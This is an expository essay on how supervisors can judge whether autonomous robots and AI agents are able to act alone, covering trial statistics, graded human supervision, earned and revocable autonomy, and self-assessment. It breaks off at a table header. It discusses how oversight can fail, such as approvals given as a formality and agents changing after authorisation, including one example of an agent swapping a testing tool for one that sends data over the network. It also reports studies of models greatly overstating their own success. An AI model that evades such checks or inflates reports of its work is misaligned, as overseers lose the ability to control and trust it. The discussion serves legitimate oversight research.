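In some cases no number of further successes is enough. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that decides whether to let a self-driving car carry out a planned manoeuvre. An assessor is initially 90 per cent confident that the monitor meets a strict target and, after a long run without failures, becomes 95 per cent confident that it meets a somewhat looser one. Salako and Muhammad calculate how much confidence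 would remain if the monitor then failed once, under the most sceptical starting beliefs the assessor's evidence allows.

The result depends on what the assessor knows about the monitor's two possible errors, intervening needlessly and missing a danger. If the evidence leaves open that a good monitor would practically never make one of these errors, a single error of that kind may mean that the monitor is not good, and later successes cannot remove the doubt. If the assessor can show that even good monitors occasionally make both errors, a finite number of later successes can restore confidence. In one case this number was about ten trillion, after an initial run of 900 billion. An assessor who had logged the failure without its type would have put the number about a thousand times lower. So a supervisor who plans to count failures should also record their type.

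### Whether the trials resemble the next task

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent and that the system's success rate stays the same. The robot made all twelve of its trips to one office, so those trips give little evidence of how it would perform going to the basement, and more trips to the same office would add little.

Some evidence suggests that repeated attempts at one task tend to have the same outcome. *LEAF* (2026), a test of robots run by AI models, gave fresh copies of a model a task instance that the model had previously failed. Pairs of runs under the same conditions had the same outcome in 54 of 60 cases for one model and 52 of 72 for another. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, but it suggests that the outcome depends a lot on the task itself.

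An average success rate can hide how consistently an agent performs each task. One agent might solve half of its tasks every time, while another solves every task half of the time. Both succeed in 50 per cent of attempts, but a supervisor can use the first well by giving it only the tasks it always solves. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore runs each task several times and reports the share of tasks that the agent solves on every run, alongside the average. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) estimates a pass rate for each task before averaging across tasks, to separate differences between tasks from noise caused by too few attempts.

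A longer run of successes can justify less confidence in a system. Salako and Muhammad repeat their analysis for an assessor who is not sure that the trials are independent. As failure-free results accumulate, the confidence they can guarantee first rises and then falls towards zero. A very long run without failures could mean that the system is excellent or that conditions have stayed easy for a long time, and the assessor cannot tell which from more failure-free results.

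The natural reply to this objection is to choose trials that resemble the work and limit the claim to what those trials cover. A supervisor could draw deliveries at random from a month of real orders, keep separate counts for each floor, and start new counts after a major change. Salako and Muhammad similarly restrict their results to the period between significant software updates or changes in the surroundings. This approach deals with changes that the supervisor knows about, but not with an unusual task that the month of orders did not include. Dividing the record into many small counts also leaves little evidence in each.

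Small changes are hard to detect even when the supervisor looks for them. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that it takes about nine runs of each agent to detect a two-point improvement in its success rate, and 36 to detect a one-point improvement. Declines of the same size take as many runs to detect, so if the robot's update lowered its success rate by one point, the supervisor would probably never find out from one delivery a day.

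### Whose threshold

A critic can also object that no amount of evidence can determine where the threshold should lie. The formula above calculates the threshold from the losses involved, but somebody has to decide how great a loss a missed parcel is. The person waiting for the parcel may judge that quite differently from the supervisor who saves money by using the robot.

This is true, but a supervisor who calls a system "able" without qualification also makes some judgement about the stakes, and with an explicit threshold the people affected can at least argue about the consequences. The threshold can also vary with the work. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends that organisations require minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent leaves a sandboxed pilot, and that they demand more of agents that act without human review.

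A threshold is also easy to change once the results are in. A supervisor who has already paid for the robot may see ten good days and then set the threshold at ten. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that testers set the minimum acceptable results before the runs begin, and add runs where results vary or mistakes have greater consequences. It also keeps the measures separate instead of merging them into one score, so that a high success rate cannot make up for broken rules.

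## Ability at a given level of supervision

A supervisor who cannot yet justify sending a robot out alone can still send it with a colleague walking beside it. The supervisor can decide each action's level of autonomy, meaning how much human involvement it requires in each situation, rather than having to judge the robot "able" or "not able". The delivery robot might cross an empty corridor alone but need a person's approval before it enters a crowded lift.

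Basich and colleagues turned this idea into a planning program that learns the right level from how people respond to the robot. They call a robot with such a program a competence-aware system. It starts with a lot of human help and reduces that help wherever people don't interfere.

This approach makes first trials much easier, because a new robot can build a record while the person beside it prevents most of the harm. People can also respond to dangers that the robot cannot detect. *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022), the journal version of the work, gives the example of black ice on a pavement. If a person refuses to let the robot cross, the program can follow that decision without having the reason for it.

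### Four levels and four signals

The program combines three models:

- The domain model describes the surroundings, including the situations that can arise, the available actions, what each action costs and where it is likely to lead.
- The autonomy model contains the levels of autonomy and a list of which levels the supervisor currently allows for each action in each situation. This list is the autonomy profile.
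- The human-feedback model estimates how a person will respond at each level, how much the person's help costs and what happens when the person takes over.

In the main example there are four levels and four signals:

| Level | What the person does | Possible signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | Performs the action | No feedback |
| 1, approved in advance | Approves or refuses before the robot acts | Approval, disapproval |
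| 2, supervised | Watches and takes over if necessary | Override, no feedback |
| 3, unsupervised | Nothing | No feedback |

Let $T(s,a,s')$ be the chance that the robot gets from situation $s$ to situation $s'$ by performing action $a$ itself. Let $\tau(s,a,s')$ be the chance of getting there when a person takes over, and let $\lambda$ give the chance of each signal. The chance of reaching $s'$ at each level is then

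$$
\begin{cases}
\tau(s,a,s') & \text{at level 0,}\\
\lambda(\text{approval})\,T(s,a,s') + \lambda(\text{disapproval})\,[s=s'] & \text{at level 1,}\\
\lambda(\text{no feedback})\,T(s,a,s') + \lambda(\text{override})\,\tau(s,a,s') & \text{at level 2,}\\
T(s,a,s') & \text{at level 3.}
\end{cases}
$$

The bracket $[s=s']$ equals 1 if the situation stays the same and 0 otherwise. Suppose the robot faces a closed door. At level 1, a refusal leaves it facing the same door. At level 2, an override probably results in an open door, but the colleague, not the robot, opens it.

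The journal version changes the levels so that a person keeps watching after approving an action, and anyone who happens to be present can override an unsupervised one. It also explains why the manual level matters. A robot that can act only with approval will never finish its job if the person always refuses, but a person working manually can finish it.

Other scales describe the human role in similar ways. Feng and colleagues name their five levels after the user's role, which changes from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They treat the level as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) makes the same distinction for organisations, and its five allowed levels range from "hands on" to "mind off".

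A higher level of autonomy does not mean a better system. In *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026) simulated a beer supply chain and found only a weak link between an agent's autonomy and its costs. More autonomy helped the agents further up the chain and harmed those closer to the customer.

Supervision also requires some way to intervene. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, found five that users could not easily stop or steer between sending a request and getting the result. Someone watching one of these agents is in practice only observing it, even if the organisation's policy describes the work as supervised.

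### Choosing a level by its cost

Basich and colleagues define a system's competence for an action as the cheapest level of autonomy, given perfect knowledge of how the person responds:

$$\chi(s,a) = \underset{l}{\operatorname{argmin}}\; q\big(s,(a,l);\lambda^{H}\big).$$

Here $\lambda^{H}$ gives the true frequencies of the person's responses, and $q$ is the expected cost of finishing the whole job, including the person's time. The highest level that the supervisor allows usually has the lowest expected cost, but a nervous supervisor might interrupt so often that asking for approval in advance would save time.

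The journal version includes a simulated car for which manual driving takes the person 10 units of effort, supervising takes 1 and an override takes a further 10. If the person overrides a manoeuvre with probability $p$, the expected effort of supervision is $1+10p$, which is less than that of manual driving whenever $p$ is below 0.9. The program would therefore attempt a manoeuvre that the person stops eight times in ten instead of handing it over from the start.

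Unsupervised driving requires nothing of the person, so by these figures it has the lowest cost, even for manoeuvres that the person would have stopped. Since the costs alone would not keep the program from choosing it, the supervisor has to restrict when the program is permitted to drive unsupervised.

### Asking before trying a new level

The program can add levels to its autonomy profile only through what Basich and colleagues call gated exploration:

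1. The program picks a level next to one that the supervisor already allows, favouring levels with a lower expected cost.
2. If the supervisor already allows the level it picked, nothing changes.
3. Otherwise, the program asks the supervisor for permission.
4. If the supervisor agrees, the program adds the level to the profile for that action in that situation.

For example, a self-driving car may be allowed to overtake only while a driver supervises. Its program learns that the driver almost never overrides it in daylight, with a clear view and little traffic. The program then requests permission to overtake unsupervised in those conditions, but still needs supervision at night.

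If the starting profile contains only levels that the supervisor would accept, every later profile does too, because adding a level requires the supervisor's consent. The journal version calls this property level-safety. It means only that the supervisor agreed to the risk, which may still be large.

The supervisor also has to choose the starting profile. Basich and colleagues recommend a strict one where failure would have serious consequences, such as near pedestrians, and a looser one elsewhere. A profile that is too strict can permanently prevent the robot from reaching the best level, while one that is too loose lets it act at the wrong level as it learns.

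### When the levels settle

Basich and colleagues prove that a system using gated exploration eventually operates at its competence in every situation, whatever it first assumed about the person. The proof requires four conditions:

- The person responds to the same situation in nearly the same way each time.
- The frequencies of the person's responses do not change.
- The robot keeps encountering every combination of situation and action.
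- A chain of neighbouring levels leads from the starting profile to the best level, and the supervisor would accept every level in the chain.

As responses accumulate, the program's estimates approach the true frequencies, and further feedback becomes less likely to change its choice of level. Exploration always gives the program some chance of trying a neighbouring level, so it eventually reaches the best one.

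The fourth condition could easily fail in an ordinary office. Suppose a supervisor would let the robot go alone but has nobody to walk beside it, and so would accept every level except level 2. A robot that starts at level 1 explores one level at a time, so it could not reach level 3 unless the supervisor added that level by hand.

### How quickly the robot learns

The theorem does not cover how long this takes, so Basich and colleagues ran simulations, averaging each result over 10 trials. A robot delivered packages across a campus with road crossings and coloured doors. The colours showed which doors it could open, but their meaning differed between buildings, and the robot had to learn what they meant from feedback. At every obstacle it started with only the manual and approved levels.

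When the robot repeated a single delivery task, the share of its actions at each level changed as follows:

| Level | Delivery 0 | Delivery 25 | Delivery 100 | Delivery 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 12.5% | 25.0% | 18.2% | 12.5% |
| Approved in advance | 45.8% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Supervised | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unsupervised | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |

By delivery 150, the robot was using the best level in nearly all the situations it could still encounter on its route, and in about 90 per cent of all situations on the campus. This took about 275 feedback signals, or fewer than two per delivery. In another experiment, the start and destination changed at random. The robot took about 450 deliveries and 375 signals to use the best level in nearly 100 per cent of situations across the whole campus, so it was also ready for deliveries it had never made.

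A simulated car had to pass an obstacle by driving into the oncoming lane. It needed approval before entering the lane, then drove under supervision, because stopping there to wait for an answer would have been dangerous. With fewer than 60 signals, the car was using the best level in almost 90 per cent of situations, and it eventually passed the obstacle unsupervised. In the journal version, the car needed slightly more than 100 signals in a similar test. It was allowed to drive unsupervised only if the estimated chance of an override was below 5 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for ordinary navigation.

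These numbers are small, but software simulated the person in all of these tests. The results show that the program can learn a fairly regular pattern of responses, not that people respond so regularly. They also measure how often the robot used the most efficient level given those responses, not how often it delivered on time.

The journal version also tests less reliable supervisors. A simulated person who was consistent 80 per cent of the time had to give roughly twice as many signals as more consistent people did. Another started at 60 per cent and improved with every trip, and the program learned about as quickly from this person as from people who were consistent at least 90 per cent of the time. An inexperienced supervisor's early mistakes may therefore do little lasting damage, as long as the supervisor learns.

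Some of the data came from two safety drivers who supervised a prototype self-driving car. Basich and colleagues compared the drivers' overrides with the features in the car's model. The features that correlated with one driver's overrides often differed from those that correlated with the other's. No feature had a correlation stronger than about 0.40 for one driver or 0.55 for the other, so the model probably lacked much of what the drivers were reacting to.

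### The supervisor's share of competence

Basich and colleagues stress that competence belongs to the human and the system together, because it depends on the person's responses. A robot has lower competence with a supervisor who underestimates it than with a well-informed one, even if it performs equally well for both. One reason to define competence this way is that it avoids an arbitrary performance threshold. The definition also suits a manager who is planning staff time, since a robot that drives well still takes up a colleague's time if that colleague is nervous and has to stay beside it.

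The level of supervision people choose for an autonomous system is not the best guide to what it can do. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers who work with AI coding agents, found that the autonomy developers reported giving agents varied much more between developers than between activities. Twelve per cent closely supervised the agent even for testing, and 13 per cent let it work independently even for planning. Some of these developers may have had better agents or riskier projects, but personal habits could produce the same pattern.

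A supervisor who approves too much is more dangerous than one who approves too little. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment on permission prompts in which participants approved between 40 and 67 per cent of the overreaching actions they saw, depending on how the permissions worked. A competence-aware system would treat each of those approvals as evidence that it could act more freely.

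*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* notes that if approvals are a formality, the agent's real level of autonomy is higher than its stated level. It recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. Testers can also insert proposals that contain a serious mistake to see whether reviewers notice, and block those proposals before they take effect. A supervisor who wants to rely on approvals as evidence should probably do this from the start.

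*Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the person supervising the system understands it well enough to prevent any action it cannot perform successfully. This comes close to assuming that the supervisor already knows what the robot can do. But people can often recognise a bad move without being able to list the robot's limits in advance, which makes the assumption more reasonable. It is weakest where mistakes are hard to see, as with a fluent but false summary of a contract.

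### Reasons the robot does not know about

A person's consistent responses can look random to a robot if its model leaves out the reasons for them. Suppose a colleague always lets the robot open light doors and never lets it open heavy ones. If the model does not include door weight, the robot can learn only that the colleague approves about half the time. It may then keep asking about every door, or leave them all to people.

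*Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* uses this apparent randomness to find features missing from the program's model. The program looks for situations in which it has plenty of feedback but cannot confidently predict any response. It then searches the sensor data its model does not yet use for a feature that correlates with the different responses. It adds the feature if this improves its predictions on feedback set aside for testing.

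In the simulation, the robot's model at first included only the traffic at crossings and whether doors were open. The simulated person also considered visibility, door size and whether a door opened by pushing or pulling. Basich and colleagues added misleading clues, such as door colours that matched door sizes throughout one building. The program still found the right features when it made deliveries all over the campus, and it reached the best level in nearly every situation. On a single repeated route, it never found the missing feature for crossings, because it used only one crossing and had nothing to compare it with. An unmodified program on that route used the best level in fewer than 40 per cent of the situations it had visited.

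The method can find only features that the sensors record, and the features it finds may have nothing to do with ability. In the journal version, one simulated person takes over when another car is waiting behind, out of consideration for the other driver. The program learns to hand over control in that situation, although the car drives no worse with another car behind it.

### More than one supervisor

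Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein (2023), in *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness*, criticise the original model for assuming a single person who is always consistent and never performs badly, when in fact people get tired and differ in skill. In their example, a robot can reach a valuable destination only by crossing ice, which is safe with an expert operator but not with an apprentice. Each is on duty half the time. The original program does not distinguish between them, so it estimates that human help on ice works about half the time, and the robot always goes to a less valuable destination. The extended program tracks who is on duty, so the robot crosses the ice only with the expert's help.

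Mahmud and colleagues also simulated a drone that took photographs with help from an operator who was sometimes busy. The extended program learned to use the best level in every situation, and the original did so in 78 per cent of them. When fully trained versions were compared, the extended program scored 188 overall against the original's 116. It scored lower on the photography itself, 213 against 260, but it used far less of the operator's time, which took 24 off its score instead of 144. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much the photographs are worth compared with the operator's time.

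This extension requires the program to have up-to-date information on each operator, including whether they are busy and how good their connection is. It also prevents a supervisor from recording a single level for the robot without specifying who will help it. The delivery robot might use a crowded lift when an experienced colleague is helping it, but not when a new one is.

### When the system gets worse

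Gated exploration can add levels to the autonomy profile but never removes one. If a robot's worn wheels lead to more overrides, the program can still select a lower level, but the higher level stays in the profile until somebody deletes it.

The program may also react slowly. Suppose it estimates the chance of an override as the share of all supervised trips so far that were overridden, and the robot has made 200 such trips with two overrides. If the robot then breaks down so badly that the colleague overrides every trip, the share will take 33 more trips to exceed 15 per cent, the limit for new permissions in the simulated navigation. Discounting old evidence, as Wang and colleagues do, would shorten this delay.

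At the unsupervised level, the original model has no feedback, so a robot that gets worse there can keep failing without the program learning from it. The journal version lets a bystander override an unsupervised action, but its navigation test assumes that this never happens. The program also stops exploring once the expected benefit of further feedback is small, so it will not return to supervision just to check. Basich and colleagues expect the person's responses to settle only if the system's underlying capabilities stay fixed, so the theorem does not cover a bad software update.

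A supervisor can deal with this by occasionally sending a colleague along on unsupervised trips and by restoring the starting profile after any major change. The model includes neither measure, and both use up some of the labour the robot was supposed to save.

### Earned autonomy for software agents

Recent designs for software agents include rules for reducing autonomy as well as increasing it. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives an agent a separate level of autonomy for each skill. The agent at first only observes, then writes drafts that a person reviews in full, then proposes outputs that need approval before they take effect, and finally works alone under monitoring.

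The agent's correction rate is the share of outputs in a batch that a person had to correct. After the observation stage, which ends when a person authorises it, promotion requires all of the following:

- The correction rate is lower than it was three batches earlier.
- The rate is no higher than a fixed limit.
- If there is an automatic quality scorer, enough of the outputs pass it.
- A person authorises the promotion.

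Demotion happens automatically, without authorisation, if the correction rate goes above another limit or the agent's inputs become too unfamiliar. To regain its level, the agent has to meet the promotion conditions again.

Because promotion requires the correction rate to fall, an agent that needs no corrections from the start can never qualify, while one that starts badly and improves can. Requiring only that the rate has not risen would fix this. Weber and Taneja note that a low correction rate may mean that the reviewer has stopped paying attention, and they recommend planting occasional errors to check.

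The experiment does not test these promotion rules, so it does not show that the software promotes the right agents. It used 40 to 60 prompts per condition, and a language model scored the answers. The average quality score fell from 0.957 to 0.930 when the requests moved to a new topic, then returned to 0.957 after the program switched to another way of producing answers. This suggests that software can detect and repair a drop in measured quality.

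*Soei* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for coding agents, with separate levels for each class of task. An agent earns a level through its results on a fixed set of tests and loses it automatically if its results on repeated tests or in real work become too poor, for example after a model upgrade. Repeating the tests can reveal a decline even when nobody is supervising the agent's daily work, as long as the tests resemble that work.

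Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, worry about an agent that changes while its permissions stay the same. A user might authorise a coding agent to investigate a failed test, after which the agent replaces a local testing tool with one that sends data over the network. In their design, the user sets a ceiling $B$ on the effects the agent may have. If the software proposes authority $P^{\text{prop}}$, the agent gets only the part that lies below the ceiling:

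$$P = P^{\text{prop}} \cap B.$$

The software can reduce the agent's authority at any time but needs specified evidence to increase it, and only the user can raise the limit on that authority. The user also lists the changes to the agent or its task after which the permission remains valid. Any other change suspends the permission, even if the agent's next action would be harmless.

Zhang and Zhang do not let an agent's good performance raise the ceilings that users set on the protected effects it may cause, because a long run of successes does not show that the agent can resist malicious instructions, and the agent may have produced the evidence itself. They prove that the agent cannot exceed these ceilings if an external monitor checks every relevant action, correctly bounds its effects and is out of the agent's reach. The proof does not show that the agent's actions are useful or what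 the user wanted, so the ceilings limit the damage from a wrong judgement of ability but do not make the judgement more accurate.

### The robot's record by level of supervision

A competence-aware system learns from people's responses, but the delivery robot's record lists only successes and a failure. Suppose, then, that a colleague walks beside the robot from day 1 and takes over only when the lift breaks on day 11. The program estimates the chance of an override by Laplace's rule of succession, counting each override as a failure. One supervisor lets the robot go alone once this estimate falls below 0.15, and a stricter one waits until it falls below 0.05.

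| Time | Limit of 0.15 | Limit of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Supervised | Supervised |
| Day 6 | Unsupervised | Supervised (estimate 0.14) |
| End of day 10 | Unsupervised | Supervised (estimate 0.08) |
| End of day 11 | Unsupervised | Supervised (estimate 0.15) |
| End of day 12 | Unsupervised | Supervised (estimate 0.14) |
| Day 13 | Unsupervised | Supervised (estimate 0.14) |

Under the looser limit, nobody is with the robot to override it when it finds the lift out of order, so the program receives no signal and the failure changes nothing. The person waiting for the parcel may complain, but the program doesn't help the supervisor decide how to respond.

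Under the stricter limit, the colleague carries the parcel upstairs, and the program records an override. If the program's model does not include the state of the lift, the robot needs 27 more trips without an override after day 12 before it can go alone. If the model includes the state of the lift, the override counts only against trips with a broken lift, and the robot needs eight more trips with a working one.

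The software update on day 13 affects neither estimate, but it is much riskier under the looser limit, because the new software makes its first delivery with nobody watching, whereas under the stricter limit a colleague is there to step in. The rules for software agents would treat the update differently. With *Soei*'s tests, the robot would keep its level only if the new version passed. Under Zhang and Zhang's design, the robot would stop work at once unless the supervisor had listed software updates among the changes that don't end its permission.

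## The system's own estimate of whether it will succeed

A delivery robot waiting at a lift can detect that the doors have stayed shut for two minutes, while the supervisor in the post room knows only that the parcel has not arrived. The robot also has its map, its planned route and its sensor readings, most of which the supervisor never receives. So it may make sense to have the robot estimate its own chance of success and report it. The estimate applies to one task on one occasion, so it can change overnight even if the robot's track record does not.

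*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) describes a ground vehicle whose operator works from a distant command centre, over a link too slow to carry all of the vehicle's sensor data.

### Five factors

Israelsen and colleagues point out that engineers routinely calculate how far a design exceeds its requirements. They want autonomous systems to calculate similar margins for their own tasks. Their framework, Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, is mainly for systems that plan by predicting where their actions will lead. It has five factors:

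- **Alignment with the user's intent:** has the system turned the instruction into the right goal?
- **Model and data validity:** do the system's predictions match what it observes?
- **Solver quality:** does its planning method find good enough plans?
- **Expected outcomes:** if the system follows its plan, how good are the likely results?
- **Past experience:** how did similar tasks go?

A robot can do well on one factor and badly on another. In one of Israelsen and colleagues' simulations, a delivery vehicle had the best possible plan for evading a pursuer, but its outlook was as bad as it could be because the road layout made capture certain.

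Israelsen and colleagues give detailed methods for only two factors, solver quality and expected outcomes. For solver quality, they compare the results of the system's plans with those of a trusted reference planner. They consider intent and past experience especially hard to quantify.

### Computing an outcome assessment

The robot's program assesses expected outcomes by simulating the task many times and comparing the results with the supervisor's minimum. Suppose the minimum is arrival by noon, and the program simulates 100 deliveries. The robot arrives 20 minutes early in 90 of them and 60 minutes late in the other 10.

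1. The average gain over all 100 runs, counting late runs as zero, is $U = 0.9 \times 20 = 18$ minutes.
2. The average shortfall, counting early runs as zero, is $L = 0.1 \times 60 = 6$ minutes.
3. The score is

$$I_O = \frac{U-L}{U+L} = \frac{18-6}{18+6} = 0.5.$$

The score ranges from −1, when every run falls short of the minimum, to +1, when every run exceeds it. Conlon and colleagues label scores within 0.25 of zero "fair", scores from 0.25 to 0.75 "good", and higher scores "very good". Scores from −0.25 to −0.75 are "bad", and lower scores are "very bad". This robot would report "good" confidence.

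The formula needs checking before anyone uses it, because the 2022 paper prints it as

$$\frac{2}{1+e^{U/L}}-1.$$

If $U/L$ is positive, this score is never above zero and falls towards −1 as the results improve, so the best robots would report "very bad" confidence. Israelsen and colleagues later print $-\log(U/L)$ in the exponent. With that change, the score simplifies to the fraction in step 3 and fits the scale that *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018) had described, where +1 means complete confidence. The logarithm is needed as well as the minus sign, because without it no score could fall below zero. The reports computed for the 2022 experiment ranged from "very bad" to "very good", so the mistake is probably only in the printed formula.

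Even the correct score is not a probability of success, because it depends on how early or late the runs are. If the ten late runs were only two minutes late, the score would rise to 0.98, although the robot would miss the noon deadline just as often. The score would also be 0.5 if 99 runs were one minute early and one was 33 minutes late. For a strict deadline, it makes more sense to use Israelsen and colleagues' alternative, which compares only the chances of success and failure. With a success rate of $p$, that score is $2p-1$, or 0.8 for this robot, and the supervisor still has to decide what score is high enough.

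### Do the reports help?

Conlon and colleagues tested these reports on 155 people recruited online. Each participant guided a simulated robot across a partly hidden map to a goal. Driving into a crater ended the task, and debris could knock the robot off course while it drove itself. Participants could drive by hand, let the robot drive or abort the task. They lost a little of their bonus for each manual move, more for aborting and all of it for failing.

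For each map, the program ran 100 simulations to compute the robot's confidence. Conlon and colleagues randomly assigned participants to robots that reported this confidence or robots that gave randomly chosen reports. They also varied the driving, so that some robots drove well and others ignored their plan about half the time. Every participant also did some tasks without a report.

Participants failed less often with informed reports than with none (chi-squared 19.8, p < 0.0001). Conlon and colleagues give the effect size, Cramér's V, as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the usual formula gives about 0.15 for that chi-squared value and 904 tasks. The test treats the tasks as independent, although each participant did about eight, so the p-value probably overstates the evidence. Some of the avoided failures may have become aborted tasks instead of successes, since participants aborted more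 often when they had a report. Aborting can still be the right decision if the alternative is losing the robot.

Informed reports did not significantly increase participants' stated trust in the robot's capability (p = 0.06) or reliability (p = 0.25), but good driving increased both considerably. Conlon and colleagues suggest that participants were rating the driving rather than the quality of the reports. Higher trust is a doubtful goal anyway, because an accurate report of low confidence should make people trust the robot less with that task.

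Participants tended to follow the robot's reports, including the random ones, whether or not they were accurate. They drove more themselves after a "bad" or "very bad" report and left more of the driving to the robot after a better one. Conlon and colleagues left the random reports out of their tests of failures and trust, so they did not establish that informed reports work better than random ones. But if people follow any report they get, a robot that misjudges itself could do more harm than one that reports nothing.

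### Reassessing during the task

A report from the start of a task can soon be out of date. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, developed a method for updating it when the robot's observations depart from its predictions:

1. Before the task, the program simulates it, reports its confidence and saves the predictions for each moment.
2. During the task, it compares each observation with the prediction for that moment, using a "surprise index". This is the total probability of all observations less likely than the actual one, so a value near zero means a big surprise.
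3. If the index falls below 0.05, the program simulates the rest of the task from the current situation and reports its new confidence.

Suppose the simulations predict that the distance the delivery robot travels in two minutes is normally distributed, with a mean of 100 metres and a standard deviation of 5 metres. If the robot has travelled 92 metres, the index is about 0.11 and the program does not reassess. At 85 metres, the index is about 0.003 and the program reassesses.

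Conlon and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that chose between three delivery points on a map with craters and dust, making 100 attempts under each condition. When the map stayed accurate, a robot that assessed its chances only at the start did as well as one that could reassess, and both made more deliveries than one that chose at random. When the obstacles moved after ten steps without the robot's knowledge, the robot that reassessed made significantly more deliveries than either of the others. In a second test, its confidence fell when obstacles appeared and rose when they disappeared. The simulated robot had an advantage over real robots because its model of the world was exactly right except for obstacles it had not yet seen.

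*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) reports that the surprise check took about 0.003 seconds and a full reassessment about 46 seconds. Raising the trigger above 0.05 makes the reported confidence more accurate but uses more computing time. The designer also has to choose what the program monitors, because a robot that checks only its position will not detect a parcel falling off.

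### Questioning the robot

*Can You Do This?* (Frasca, Krause and colleagues, 2020) proposes a framework for questioning a robot before, during and after a mission. Beforehand, the supervisor can ask whether the robot can do the task, how it would do it and how likely it is to succeed. During the mission, the supervisor can ask about progress and changes of plan, and afterwards about what happened and what the robot could do better.

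Frasca and colleagues demonstrated part of this on Nao, a small humanoid robot. When asked about dancing, the robot listed the steps and estimated its chance of success at 0.9. Partway through the dance, it correctly named the previous, current and next steps. Afterward, its estimate was 0.91667, the same as if the program had started with 4.5 successes in five attempts and added one successful attempt. For a new task made up of familiar steps, the program estimates the chance of success by multiplying the chances for each step.

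The estimates in this demonstration are crude. The robot would still have reported 0.9 halfway through the dance, because the program ignored completed steps. The program also kept a single probability for each action, regardless of the surroundings. A delivery robot using it would report its usual probability even when the lift was broken, although a separate check of the action's preconditions could stop the robot if they included a working lift.

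### Can a poor performer judge itself?

The main objection to self-assessment is that a system that is bad at a task may be equally bad at judging whether it can do the task. Most of the recent evidence comes from prompting AI models for their chances of success, which is different from computing a score from simulations.

Researchers test the system's estimates for calibration and discrimination. Estimates are well calibrated if, for example, tasks given an 80 per cent chance of success succeed about 80 per cent of the time. Researchers measure discrimination with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing scores 0.5.

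A system's estimate of its own success is usually poorly calibrated. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had models estimate whether agents built on the same model would complete 100 difficult programming tasks. When GPT-5.2 Codex reviewed the finished work, its average estimate was 73 per cent, but only 35 per cent of the attempts had succeeded. For Gemini 3 Pro the figures were 77 and 22 per cent. These reviews were also poor at telling successes from failures, with AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. Estimates made before the work began were slightly better at this, though not significantly so, perhaps because seeing a plausible solution makes the reviewing model more confident. Estimates made during the work often fell, but by about as much for successes as for failures.

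Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. For GPT-5.2 Codex, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad work about equally, so it did not help distinguish good work from bad.

Experiencing failure helps some models decide whether to attempt a task. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of nine coding contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. Each contract had a 50 per cent chance of being one the model could complete. The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high. As results came in, Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned more, mainly because they accepted fewer contracts. They got only slightly better at telling which contracts they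 could complete.

Newer models still have these problems. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, as agents doing household tasks in a simulation that sometimes made actions fail or undid earlier progress. All eight were generally overconfident and often missed setbacks. In one case, an agent dropped a piece of bread, and the model concluded from the empty hand that the agent had eaten it, although the bread was visible on the floor. Models that performed the tasks better also tended to judge their progress better, which supports the objection.

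The estimates were still informative. AUROC across all tasks was above 0.5 for every model and type of judgement, ranging from 0.53 to 0.93. Yang and colleagues also adjusted each model's confidence with a simple formula fitted to its results on other tasks, which improved calibration in every case. In the forecasts one model made before the task, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 55 percentage points to 13.

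A supervisor can correct a robot's estimates using a log of past estimates and results. If the robot succeeds on 30 of the 50 mornings when it reports a 90 per cent chance of success, the supervisor can read "90 per cent" as about 60. The corrected estimate depends on a record of past performance, so it cannot replace one. The correction also leaves the order of the estimates unchanged, so if a robot is equally confident about every task, the supervisor still cannot tell which ones it is more likely to fail.

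Training can improve how well a model's confidence ranks its successes above its failures. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small language model to match its stated confidence to the outcome of each task. On recorded attempts in three text-based environments, the AUROC of its confidence rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. The improvement is less impressive than it looks in two of the environments, where a formula using only the number of steps taken and the length of the model's output did better.

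In live tests, the trained agent could predict from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much less able to predict which attempts at the same task would fail. A supervisor deciding which tasks to assign needs the first kind of prediction. The training did not make the agent worse at the tasks, and its self-assessment improved even though it remained a weak agent. Poor performance and poor self-assessment often go together, but a designer can improve self-assessment without first improving performance.

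### The robot's record under self-assessment

Suppose the delivery robot has an accurate model of the building and simulates each trip before it sets out, with delivery by noon as the minimum acceptable outcome. One version of the robot receives the lift's status from the building's computer, while another has only its own sensors.

| Time | Robot that receives the lift's status | Robot with only its own sensors |
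|---|---|---|
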